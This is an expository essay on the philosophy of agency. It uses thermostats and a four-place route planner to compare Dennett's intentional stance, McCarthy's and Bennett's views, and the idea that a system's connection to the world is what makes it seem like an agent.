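# When a simple machine counts as an agent: thermostats, route planners and the intentional stance

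## Two simple machines and three ways to predict them

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People easily adopt this stance toward a thermostat, saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "thinks" the room is too cold, although it does little more than compare a temperature with a setting. They adopt it less easily toward a route planner, even though the program computes much more, working through alternative routes before it answers.

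The contrast is based on how people ordinarily talk, and some readers will feel it more strongly than others. It came up in discussion of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report on whether artificial intelligence will arrive as a collection of services for bounded tasks or as a single general agent. One explanation is that a thermostat senses, computes over and changes the same real thing, the warmth of a room. Rival explanations depend on how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts a system's behavior, whether the system compares alternatives internally, or whether it has purposes of its own. All of these explanations draw on details of how the two machines work.

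### The thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees Celsius. The device switches the heater on when the temperature falls below 19.5 and off when it rises above 20.5. It leaves the heater as it is between those temperatures.

If the room is at 19.4 degrees on a cold morning, the heater comes on. If it warms the room by a tenth of a degree a minute, the room reaches 20 after six minutes, and the heater stays on. After eleven minutes the room passes 20.5 and the heater goes off. If the room then cools half as fast as it warmed, it takes twenty minutes to fall to 19.5, where the heater starts again. This cycle of ten minutes of heating and twenty of cooling then repeats for as long as the weather holds.

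The gap between the two thresholds keeps every slight draught from flipping the switch, as would happen with a single threshold at 20 degrees. Because of the gap, temperature alone does not determine whether the heater is on. At exactly 20 degrees, it is on if the room has been warming and off if the room has been cooling. The device stores only the current position of the switch. A machine like this, which acts on its current input without comparing alternatives, is a controller.

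The heater warms the air, and the air warms the sensor that controls the heater. This is a closed loop, in which the system's outputs change what it later senses. If someone opens a window and the room cools from 20.5 to 19.5 degrees in five minutes instead of twenty, the heater comes on after five. The thermostat does this without any information about windows. But a candle burning under the sensor will keep the heater off while the far side of the room goes cold.

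A thermostat has a target temperature, which people can name when they say what the thermostat wants. Google's *Smart Home Thermostat Guide*, which is for developers of connected devices, uses this target to distinguish thermostats from ordinary heaters with "high" and "low" buttons. Such a heater would not serve as the example because it has no target temperature to name.

### The route planner

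The planner's map has four places, A, B, C and D, and five one-way roads. A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5 and C to D takes 8. A driver at A wants to get to D, and three routes lead there.

| Route | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–D | 4 + 5 | 9 |
| A–C–D | 2 + 8 | 10 |
| A–C–B–D | 2 + 1 + 5 | 8 |

On a map this small, a program could add up the time for every route and pick the lowest total. A real road network has far too many routes for that, so a planner needs a faster method. One common method records the quickest time found so far to each place. Here it begins with B at 4 minutes and C at 2. It takes the nearest place, C, and follows the roads out of it, which lowers B to 3 minutes and puts D at 10. It then follows the road from B to D, which lowers D to 8. No unexplored place is nearer than D, so the program displays A–C–B–D, 8 minutes. "Search"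 here means generating and comparing alternatives in this way before giving an output.

Now someone marks the road from C to B as closed. The program drops that road, which leaves two routes, and displays A–B–D, 9 minutes. No programmer had to write a rule for this closure, because the search handles the loss of any road in the same way.

If the road is reopened on the map and a river then floods it, but nobody marks the change, the five numbers are the same as before. The planner therefore displays A–C–B–D, 8 minutes, and the driver reaches C and finds water across the road. If she asks for a route from there, the program compares 6 minutes through B with 8 minutes on the direct road to D and directs her into the flood again. Many commercial planners use live traffic reports and would drop the road once the flood was reported, but the planner in this example has only its stored map.

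### The three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a system's behavior, which he called stances. He introduced them in *Intentional Systems* (1971) through the problem of predicting a chess-playing computer's next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact. Someone who knew the metals, the dimensions and the distance to the contact could calculate the temperature at which the heater starts. One could predict the route planner the same way, but one would have to follow electrical charge through an enormous number of transistors to learn that the screen will show the letters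 A, C, B and D. Dennett thought such a calculation was possible in principle for the chess computer but pointless in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. If the contact has corroded, the heater will not start, and if the phone's battery is flat, no route will appear.

To predict a system from the design stance, we ignore its materials and assume it will work as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The account of the thermostat's half-hour cycle above was mostly a design-stance prediction. It used the two thresholds and did not mention metal strips, though it also relied on the rates at which the room warms and cools, which are plain physics. For the route planner, a design-stance prediction means carrying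 out the program's procedure by hand, as with the times to B, C and D above. Both predictions fail if a part is broken.

It is somewhat unclear what the design stance assumes. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) point out that a predictor can take it in two ways. She can simply assign functions to parts: the strip registers temperature, and the contact switches the heater. Or she can reason about the engineer, who presumably left a gap between the thresholds to spare the heater constant switching. Vermaas and colleagues call these the teleological design stance and the intentional designer stance, and argue that people use both. Either works for predicting a thermostat, but the second already involves attributing beliefs and desires to the engineer. A person who says what a thermostat is "for" may be talking about the engineer without noticing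 it.

In his later paper, Dennett describes the intentional stance as a fixed order of steps. We first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and after that what it ought to desire. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires in light of those beliefs. Philosophers call beliefs and desires "intentional" because they are about something, as a belief that the milk has gone off is about the milk. This technical sense has little to do with doing things on purpose. In the chess example, Dennett uses "rational" to mean only that the design is the best one for a given goal, under given constraints and with the information the system has.

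The thermostat's purpose is to keep a room at 20 degrees, so one ascribes to it a desire for 20 degrees, a belief that the room is at 19.4 and a belief that the heater warms the room. A rational agent with those beliefs and that desire would turn the heater on, and the thermostat does. But this way of predicting is rough. When a cooling room reaches 19.8 degrees, one would predict by the same reasoning that the heater will start, but it does not start until the temperature falls below 19.5. One can repair this by ascribing a further desire not to switch too often, but the person who read the two thresholds off the design could predict correctly without that repair.

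With the route planner, we ascribe beliefs about the roads and a desire to show the fastest way. The stance saves real work here: when C to B is closed on the map, a person who has never heard of search methods can see that A–B–D is the best route left among the four remaining roads and predict that the planner will display it. The flood calls for more care, because anyone who assumes the planner knows about the water will predict the wrong route. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. The planner has received no information about the flood, so we ascribe the false belief that the road is open and predict the route correctly.

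Ascribing beliefs about the roads to the planner helps somewhat to predict what it will do, because its five stored travel times affect what appears on the screen. Storing the information is not enough. A printed copy of the planner's map in a drawer holds the same times, but they don't affect anything the paper does. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The sheikh possesses the information in one sense, but not in the sense that would help anyone predict what he will do.

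It is less obvious which desire to ascribe to the planner. "It wants the driver to reach D quickly" and "it wants to display the route with the lowest total" lead to the same prediction when she sets out from A, but to different predictions when she asks again from C. A rational agent who wanted her to arrive and kept track of her would begin to suspect a problem with the road to B. This planner keeps no record of her first request, so the desire to display the route with the lowest total predicts its behavior better.

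So we can use the intentional stance, at least to some degree, to predict both machines. Dennett calls a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way an intentional system, and he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being such a system.

People can take different stances towards the same machine without contradiction. In Dennett's chess computer example, an opponent will take the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program will take the design stance, and a repairer will take the physical stance. According to Vermaas and colleagues, people usually move from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, because each step makes prediction easier. They move back when the easier predictions turn out wrong. The thermostat at 19.8 degrees is a small example of moving back.

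These questions are separate from whether either machine is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience. We can ask whether a thermostat pursues 20 degrees without supposing that it feels the cold. Dennett likewise took the intentional stance towards the chess computer regardless of whether it was conscious.

### What the parts of each machine deal with

In this report, the ontology of a part of a system is the set of things and differences that the part can register, compute over or affect. This is narrower than the usual meaning in philosophy, the study of what exists. An input, a search and an output can each have a different ontology. The thermostat does not search in the sense defined above, so its middle entry in the table below is the comparison it makes.

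| | Thermostat | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The temperature at the sensor; the setting on the dial | The start and destination that the user enters; the roads, times and closures that someone has put on the map |
| Search, or what stands in its place | Whether the reading is below 19.5 or above 20.5, and whether the heater is on | Four places, the open roads between them, and the total minutes of each route |
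| Output | The heater, on or off, and through it the temperature of the room | A route and a number of minutes on a screen |

The table helps classify the obstacles described earlier. The thermostat's ontology does not include an open window, but its input includes the drop in temperature that the window causes. The planner's ontology includes neither the unmarked flood nor its effects. It does include a closure marked on the map, so the planner can route around it. The outputs also differ, because the heater warms the room whether or not anyone is home, while the route on the screen moves a car only if a driver follows it.

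The middle row is harder to fill in than it looks, because what a computation is about depends at least partly on what supplies its input and what uses its output. Dennett notes that the mechanism inside a thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to a different sensor and device. The mechanism only checks whether a number is below one threshold, above another, or between them, whether or not that number is a temperature. Similarly, the planner's five numbers could be the prices of five freight connections instead of minutes on five roads, and the search would go through the same steps and pick the same path.

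## The view that successful prediction makes an agent

If the same internal steps could be about either temperatures or water levels, looking inside a machine is not enough to tell what it believes or wants, or whether it believes anything. Dennett starts from behavior instead. For him, a believer is any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He writes about believers rather than agents, but most people would call something an agent if it acts on its beliefs to get what it desires, so his thesis is also a view about agency.

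The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. Dennett compares his strategy with astrology. If birth dates could be used to predict how certain people would behave, we could call those people "astrological systems" and ask why the method worked on them. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people. "Voluminously" presumably means that the stance must yield many predictions, which matters when the object is very simple.

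### Choosing the beliefs and desires

The thesis would be empty if a predictor could choose beliefs and desires afterwards to fit what had happened. Dennett guards against this by allowing only the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. Most of these beliefs will be true. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he seems to see a snake and that he is sitting in a bar. The route planner's false belief about the flooded road has a similar explanation, since the road was open when someone last edited the map.

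With people, the predictor starts from desires that nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. She then adds desires for whatever they believe is good for them or will help them get something else they want. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. With a thermostat or a route planner, she has to start from what the thing is for. She always assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the standard as the evidence requires. She only has to work out whether the system will reach the conclusions that affect what it does next, not everything that follows from its beliefs.

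Predictions made from the intentional stance are often coarse. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. We can use the stance to identify those few even when we can't predict which one the player will choose. Similarly, we can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but we may be able to predict that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength because such predictions don't depend on the details of how the system carries out its decisions.

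The strategy works on a surprising range of things. Dennett describes clams as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and some varieties of apple tree as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett admits that the collection is motley and that some examples may be mere metaphors or worse, but he declines to separate real believers from things we only treat as believers. The strategy works a little even in the worst cases, and he thinks this distinguishes them from objects on which it never works.

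### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking and supposes that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If correct prediction were enough to make something a believer, the lectern would be one, and so would everything else.

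Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its belief and desire to fit that. His rules also exclude it for a reason he does not spell out, which is that a lectern has no senses through which it could learn where it is.

The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for an intentional system, though Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Because its behavior varies with what its sensor registers, someone who knows nothing about its thresholds can ascribe to it a single desire, for 20 degrees, and correctly predict that the heater will run on a freezing morning and stay off on a hot afternoon.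 Dennett does not say how much predictive power is enough, a question that later researchers have tried to answer mathematically.

But how much the stance adds depends on what the predictor already knows. An engineer who understands the thermostat gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to it, just as we gain nothing by ascribing them to the lectern. Dennett himself describes such talk as a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude. Even the cleverest engineers fall back on it for something as complicated as a space probe, but perhaps only because their minds are limited too. If so, the same machine could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, which Dennett agrees would be intolerable.

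The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the objection to people. He imagined Martians who can predict all human behavior from physics, particle by particle, much as a clever engineer can predict what a simple thermostat will do. On Wall Street, they see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids, yet they know days in advance what figure will appear as the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to ascribe a belief to anyone, so it seems that from their point of view we are not believers either.

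Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have dialed with another finger or used other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Someone who doesn't see this has missed a pattern that only a person who thinks about what the broker wants can describe.

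He adds a contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the phone. She says that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that two people will arrive by car within the hour, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the driver will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance.

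Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards a system, but that how well the stance would predict its behavior is an objective fact. He allows that the patterns the stance picks out in behavior can be imperfect. When someone deceives himself, for instance, two different sets of beliefs may fit his behavior about equally well, and there may be no fact about which set he holds.

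This answer is convincing for the stockbroker but less so for the thermostat. Thermostats also come in many physical forms, and a Martian who tracked only the particles would miss what a metal strip and an electronic sensor have in common. But he could see it from the design stance, where the rule "the heater comes on below 19.5 and goes off above 20.5" describes both devices without mentioning belief. Nobody has a comparably short description of the stockbroker. Dennett would probably not object, because he thinks that the thermostat and the human being differ only in degree, and that gradually adding senses and abilities could turn the first into the second.

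### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats. He considered an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since we can understand the device without them. He admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke people who regarded all such talk as sloppy thinking, and the philosopher John Searle later attacked him for it.

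McCarthy's thermostat works like the one described earlier, but with a band of two degrees instead of one. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

McCarthy's simple scheme avoids the earlier mistake about the room that had cooled to 19.8 degrees. Under his scheme, the thermostat believes at that temperature that the room is OK, so it has no reason to act. But the predictor can know this only if she has already read the thresholds off the design, and then she doesn't need to mention beliefs.

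McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a single definition of which physical states count as which beliefs for every machine in every setting. Instead, he offered criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should include some of the obvious consequences of its members and be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should come from observation, communication or earlier beliefs. The beliefs should account for the machine's behavior as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. The machine should believe what it asserts unless it has some reason to lie. Sometimes we will also want to ascribe to the machine beliefs about itself, such as that it does not know how to do something.

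Finally, a smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one that explains no more. We therefore attribute no beliefs to a stone, because it does nothing that beliefs would explain. The same rule excludes the lectern without relying on what observers know, which makes it a useful addition to Dennett's account.

The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria in a modest way. They are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal. The device does no reasoning, so there are no consequences to check.

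McCarthy conceded that the criteria were vague, but he did not expect radically different sets of beliefs to fit a practical system equally well. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where a message almost never has two different solutions unless it is very short. A thermostat does so little that it resembles a very short message, which may be why he and Dennett could ascribe different beliefs to it without either making an obvious mistake. Only one of them included a belief about whether the boiler is on.

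Why ascribe beliefs to a machine if we have the complete text of its program? McCarthy gave six reasons, and most of them apply better to the route planner than to the thermostat:

- We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and what we do know about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
- Simulating the program may be far too slow, or we may lack the information about its surroundings that a simulation would need.
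- Ascribing beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish. "It will display the fastest open route, whichever roads are closed" is a statement of this kind.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the program's text.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps when something goes wrong. If a driver complains about being sent into a flood, a technician can guess that the planner falsely believed the road was open and go straight to the map data.
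- Two programs may differ mainly in what they believe. Suppose that two copies of the planner run the same search, but someone has marked the road from C to B as closed on only one of them. The easiest way to describe the difference is to say that one copy believes the road is closed and the other doesn't.

With the thermostat, by contrast, anyone can work out half an hour of its behavior on paper.

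McCarthy did find some use for ascribing beliefs to heating systems. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve that had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. He would also say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since this helps a repairer see that the fault is in the wires. He added that the three beliefs are the same for all thermostats, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary.

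In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a later draft for a popular magazine, McCarthy (1983) quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. Most people don't need the word "think" to understand this, but he thought it probably helped some customers. He compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. If we only ever counted single objects, we would have little use for numbers, but a theory of numbers would be worse without the number one. This is a good reason to include thermostats in a theory of belief if we already have such a theory for other machines, but it gives us little reason to think that a thermostat's beliefs explain anything.

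McCarthy largely agreed with Dennett's early paper on chess computers but thought Dennett credited these machines with too much, because almost all their beliefs were about particular positions rather than chess in general. The route planner has the same limitation. It has beliefs about five roads but no general beliefs about roads, such as that roads near a river flood after heavy rain.

### Bennett's unity condition

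McCarthy's six reasons are all about the limits of what we know and can calculate. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a better justification than that. He considered himself Dennett's ally but thought Dennett had no good reason to include thermostats.

Bennett asks why anyone should explain an animal's behavior by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. One possible answer, which he says nobody believes any more, is that chemistry cannot explain some human movements. Another is that we often don't know the chemical explanation, so we have to use beliefs and desires instead. A more permissive answer is that we need no justification, because we may look at the animal however we like. Bennett finds the last two answers in Dennett's writing, and thinks the permissive one allows the thermostat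 to count as an agent.

Bennett himself defends a different answer. Explanations by belief and desire can group together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Under what he calls the unity condition, we may use intentional terms for a system only when they group episodes in this way.

His example of failure is a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, C, in the water. The movement may well bring it food. But the same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, and this link explains the behavior without any need to mention a desire for food.

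An animal might get food in many ways. It smells, hears or sees something, and then runs, swims, climbs or kills. No single smell, sound or kind of movement occurs in all of these episodes. The situations are alike in that the animal can do something that will bring it food, and the movements are alike in that they do bring it food. We can't describe either group without the idea of getting food, and Bennett argues that this entitles us to say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

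Real animals make mistakes, so Bennett adjusts the account. The animal's situation only has to seem, to its senses, like situations in which it could get food, which Bennett calls the comparison set. The animal then has to move in a way that would probably bring it food if its situation belonged to that set. The account can therefore cover an animal that goes after food that is not there.

It can be hard to tell whether a system has made a mistake. Bennett imagines an animal that catches flies and sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of bark blowing past in the wind. We could say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it only wanted something small and dark and so made no mistake. To decide, we should look at the rest of its behavior. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies.

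The unity condition must also allow us to predict new behavior. Suppose we have seen the animal run, swim and climb for food, and now it can only get food by digging. The earlier episodes might have been a collection of unrelated habits, so we need a reason to expect that it will dig. Bennett gives two possible reasons. Evolution may have kept many different mechanisms in the animal's ancestors because each helped them get food, in which case it is no coincidence that the animal has them all. Or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food, and may already have learned about digging when we weren't watching.

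The thermostat does badly on this test. Whatever cools the room affects it in the same way, through the temperature at its sensor. Its only response is to flip a switch, even if the heater has broken down. A single mechanism links one kind of stimulus to one kind of response, as in the animal that detects chemical C. Bennett suggests that this may be why some people feel it is simply wrong to say that thermostats think and want.

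Bennett still ranks the thermostat above an ordinary vending machine. He says that the thermostat has the bare skeleton of intentionality, because it does one thing as if it wanted another and thought that this was the way to get it. The vending machine lacks even that. Even if we suppose that its goal is to take in coins, it does nothing to bring them in. Bennett also insists that it doesn't matter whether a thing is artificial. A machine would meet the condition if its behavior were varied enough in the right way.

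A statement of the two temperature thresholds already covers all thermostats, whatever their mechanisms, so we don't need the beliefs that McCarthy says they share to unify episodes that no single mechanism unifies. Each thermostat also does only one thing, unlike Bennett's food-seeker, which itself behaves in varied ways.

### The route planner under the same condition

We can apply Bennett's condition to the four-place map, although he does not discuss route planners. If each of the five roads may be open or closed, there are 32 possible maps. For a driver going from A to D, the planner displays A–C–B–D on 4 of them, A–B–D on 6 and A–C–D on 5. On the other 17 there is no route to display.

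We can describe the six maps that produce A–B–D without mentioning the fastest route: the roads from A to B and from B to D are open, and at least one of the roads from A to C and from C to B is closed. But suppose that all five roads are open and someone changes the time from C to B from 1 minute to 3. A–C–B–D then takes 10 minutes, A–C–D also takes 10, and the planner displays A–B–D, which takes 9. The description doesn't cover this case. A–B–D has the lowest total time in all seven cases, and we need that idea to group them together for the same reason that we needed the idea of getting food.

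So the planner seems to meet the unity condition far better than the thermostat does, although its outputs are all letters and numbers on a screen, which vary much less than running, swimming and climbing. A single program also produces all of them, but Bennett uses "single mechanism" to mean a fixed link between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, and the planner's search is not such a link. If any single mechanism were enough to disqualify a system, the test would strangely exclude even the cleverest animal, one that used a single general ability to work out every way of getting food.

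Bennett's treatment of the flies and the bark also supports ascribing to the planner, as earlier, the desire to display the route with the lowest total. The planner always displays that route, but doing so does not always help the driver reach D, as in the flood example.

The predictive view therefore does not explain why people more readily talk about the thermostat as having beliefs and desires, so something else must. The intentional stance saves more work with the planner than with the thermostat, and the planner's behavior has more of the unity that Bennett requires. By either measure, the planner should be the better candidate for beliefs and desires. This does not refute Dennett, because his thesis is about how well the stance works and not about how readily people take it.

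### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1993) replied to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He doubted that the unity condition could separate real intentional systems from the rest, since one theorist's unifying concept may be, to another, only inflated shorthand for a "mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is a fixed response to a stimulus, like a plant's turning towards the light. Someone could say that the food-seeking animal has no desire for food, only a long list of such responses, such as running when it smells one thing and climbing when it hears another.

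The planner is an example of what he means. If all the travel times stay fixed, a list of 32 lines, one for each map, predicts everything it will display to a driver going from A to D. We can call "it wants to display the fastest open route" a unifying concept or shorthand for the list. With 40 roads instead of five, the list would have more than a trillion lines and nobody could use it, but it would still predict everything the planner displays.

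Dennett adds that Bennett more or less concedes the point when he asks what entitles us to predict digging from running and swimming. In effect, Bennett is asking when we can expect the list to contain more lines than we have seen. He answers that we can rely on evolution or learning, and Dennett accepts this. The planner has neither evolved nor learned, but someone designed it, and Bennett allowed in passing that some form of deliberate creation would also justify the prediction.

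Dennett also accepts the details of the food-seeking example. He thinks they already follow from his own rules, which are to assume rationality and to ascribe no more than the facts require. But he rejects the idea that some systems respond to reasons perfectly or genuinely while all others only appear to. Some engineers are habit-bound and use whatever solution occurs to them, while others have brilliant insights into why one design is better than another. He sees only differences of degree between them, and doesn't think there is a point at which a system becomes responsive enough to count as genuinely responding to reasons. He agrees that the vending machine is an even worse example of an intentional system than the thermostat, and says he chose it for that reason.

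This reply works against a sharp line, but Bennett said that the justification for intentional terms was a matter of degree, and that some things could still rank too low to justify them at all. Intentional terms are useful as shorthand when they replace a long list, but the thermostat's list has only two thresholds.

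## The view that connection to the world makes the difference

People don't take the intentional stance toward the route planner more readily than toward the thermostat, even though it would save them more work with the planner. This may be because the thermostat is directly connected to the room it regulates, while the planner has no such connection to the roads on its map.

This explanation comes from an online discussion of *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had summarized. According to his summary, an AI service can be extremely good at its one task without learning while performing it. Shah objected that people mostly worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use. But a route planner plans whenever someone asks for directions, and most people regard it as a tool. So planning during use does not seem to be enough to make a program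 look like an agent.

### The thermostat web page

A visitor to a hypothetical website called "Google Thermostat Maps" types in the temperature of her room, the temperature she would like and whether her heater is on, and the page displays what the heater should do. For example, she might type 19.4, 20 and "off," and the page would display "heater on." She has to say whether the heater is on because the answer depends on it when the room's temperature is between the two thresholds.

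The page is the test case in the following argument:

1. The page and the thermostat perform the same computation.
2. The thermostat seems like an agent, at least a little, and the page doesn't.
3. So the computation alone can't be what makes the thermostat seem like an agent.
4. The thermostat takes its reading from a room and changes the temperature of that room. The page takes numbers from a visitor and puts words on a screen.
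5. So this difference in connection is what makes the thermostat seem like an agent.

Someone who never felt that a thermostat wanted anything will reject step 2. Step 5 is also open to doubt, because it follows only if the thermostat and the page differ in no other way. The page has no memory, so the visitor has to supply what the thermostat stores. A programmer could easily add memory, and the page would seem no more like an agent. The page also runs only when somebody opens it, while the thermostat works through the night. This is harder to set aside, but it may be part of the difference in connection to the world, since a page that ran all night with nobody typing would have nothing to compute.

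The argument is about how the thermostat and the web page seem, and a page that seems less like an agent might still be as predictable from the intentional stance. If we ascribe to the page a belief that the room is at 19.4 degrees and a desire to display the right heater setting, we will correctly predict what it displays, but that is only some words on a screen. By ascribing a desire for 20 degrees to the thermostat, we can predict that a room will stay near 20 degrees when the weather changes, provided the heater is strong enough. The connection therefore lets us predict more from the intentional stance even though the computation is the same, and someone who accepts the predictive view could welcome the web page as an example.

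The page seems to want the room at 20 degrees only when it is connected to both a temperature sensor and the heater. Suppose that a sensor on the wall sends the temperature to the page, but the page still only displays its answer. Someone else then has to switch the heater. Suppose instead that the visitor types in the temperature and the page switches the heater itself. If she types 15 all afternoon, the heater will run all afternoon, however warm the room gets. With both connections in place, if someone opens a window and the room cools, the heater will come on without anybody typing anything.

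*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a proposal for describing how agents might reason about themselves and their surroundings, provides useful terms for this. It supposes a boundary between an agent and its environment, and describes the traffic between them with four maps, in the mathematical sense of rules that take one thing to another:

- The observe map takes the state of the environment to what the agent's sensors receive. For the thermostat, it takes the warmth of the room to a reading.
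- The orient map takes an observation to an internal state. It can also depend on the past, as it must for a thermostat at exactly 20 degrees.
- The decide map takes an internal state to an action. The proposal gives thermostats as an example of a very simple decide map, with only a small number of actions to choose from.
- The execute map takes an action to its effect on the environment, here from a closed switch to a warmer room.

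The thermostat web page still has the orient and decide maps, but the visitor does the observing and executing. The same is true of the route planner, although its decide map involves a search.

### Rule or search, wired or only displayed

We can add a fourth machine, a driving planner, to separate the effect of the connection from the effect of the computation. The driving planner runs the same search as the planner on the phone, but it controls a car and registers where the car is.

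| | Wired to what it computes about | Output only displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule | Thermostat | Thermostat web page |
| Searches | Driving planner | Phone planner |

The two machines in each row perform the same computation. If connection to the world makes the difference, the machine on the left should seem more like an agent than the one on the right, and in both rows it plausibly does. When a car on its way to D finds the road from C to B closed and takes the direct road to D instead, we naturally say it is trying to get to D. The comparison is less clean in the bottom row, though, because a car needs many other controllers to stay on the road, and some of the apparent agency may come from them.

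Connection alone does not explain which machines seem like agents. In the left column, the driving planner and the thermostat are both connected to the world, but the planner seems more like an agent. Search makes much less difference in the right column, where the web page and the phone planner both seem like tools. So search may add a great deal to apparent agency when a machine is connected to the world, but little otherwise. These are judgments about imagined cases, and a reader who finds the phone planner more agent-like than the web page will draw a different conclusion.

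Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, raised a practical version of the case in the bottom row in the discussion of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to another that carries them out, then connect that to the Internet. Shah agreed that keeping the two services separate did not clearly solve any major problem. But he thought the combination would still differ from a system trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, because its goal would depend on what someone asked the planning service to do.

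The driving planner has the same limitation. It heads for D because a passenger asked for D, just as the thermostat maintains 20 degrees because somebody set it to 20. Shah also remarked that services can be agents if "agent" just means a system that takes actions in the real world. Wiring a planner to a car is enough to make the planner an agent by that definition, but it doesn't settle whether the planner has a lasting goal of its own, as a stronger definition requires.

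### Three conditions that the thermostat meets together

On this view, a machine counts as an agent only if its input, computation and output match one another and connect to the real world. This combines three conditions. The machine has live input if what it receives comes from the present state of the world. It has matched ontologies if its inputs, computation and outputs all concern the same things in the world. It is part of a closed loop if its outputs change what it later senses. An ordinary thermostat meets all three, so we can find out which of them matter only by considering machines that fail one condition at a time.

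We can remove the thermostat's live input by replacing its sensor with a recording of last Tuesday's temperatures. The heater still warms the room. If Tuesday was cold at three in the afternoon, the heater will come on at three today even if the sun has warmed the room to 24 degrees. An observer who did not know about the recording might at first say that the thermostat believed the room was cold. But after finding that opening a window or holding a candle to the device did not change when the heater came on, she would soon stop saying that it believed anything about this room.

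The recording also breaks the loop, because heating cannot change last Tuesday's temperatures. A simulation can keep the loop while removing the real world. Suppose a thermostat program controls a simulated heater, which raises the number the program reads next. The program still brings the number back to 20 whenever someone opens a simulated window. Many people would say it is trying to keep the simulated room at 20 degrees, much as they say the ghosts in a video game are chasing the player. So the real world may matter less than the view suggests, as long as the program's outputs affect the things it computes about.

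Mismatched ontologies are easier to find in practice. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) quoted another line from the instructions for his electric blanket, which says that if someone leaves the control on a window sill in cold air, it will "think" the entire room is cold and make the bed too hot. The control responds to a real temperature and the blanket produces real heat, but the temperature is that of the sill and the heat goes to the bed.

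This case is awkward for the view, because the mismatch did not stop anyone from ascribing thoughts to the control. The passage uses the word "think" only for controls in the wrong place; for the bedside table, where everything matches, the instructions just say to put the control there. A small mismatch seems to make us ascribe a false belief rather than no belief.

If a sensor in Oslo switched a heater in Lima, we could predict the heater correctly by saying that the device falsely believed Lima was as cold as Oslo, but nothing that happened in Lima could correct that belief. A thermostat on a bedroom window sill may also have a false belief about the room, but the belief has a sensible origin, since the temperature in one part of a bedroom is usually a good guide to the rest, and someone can correct it by moving the thermostat.

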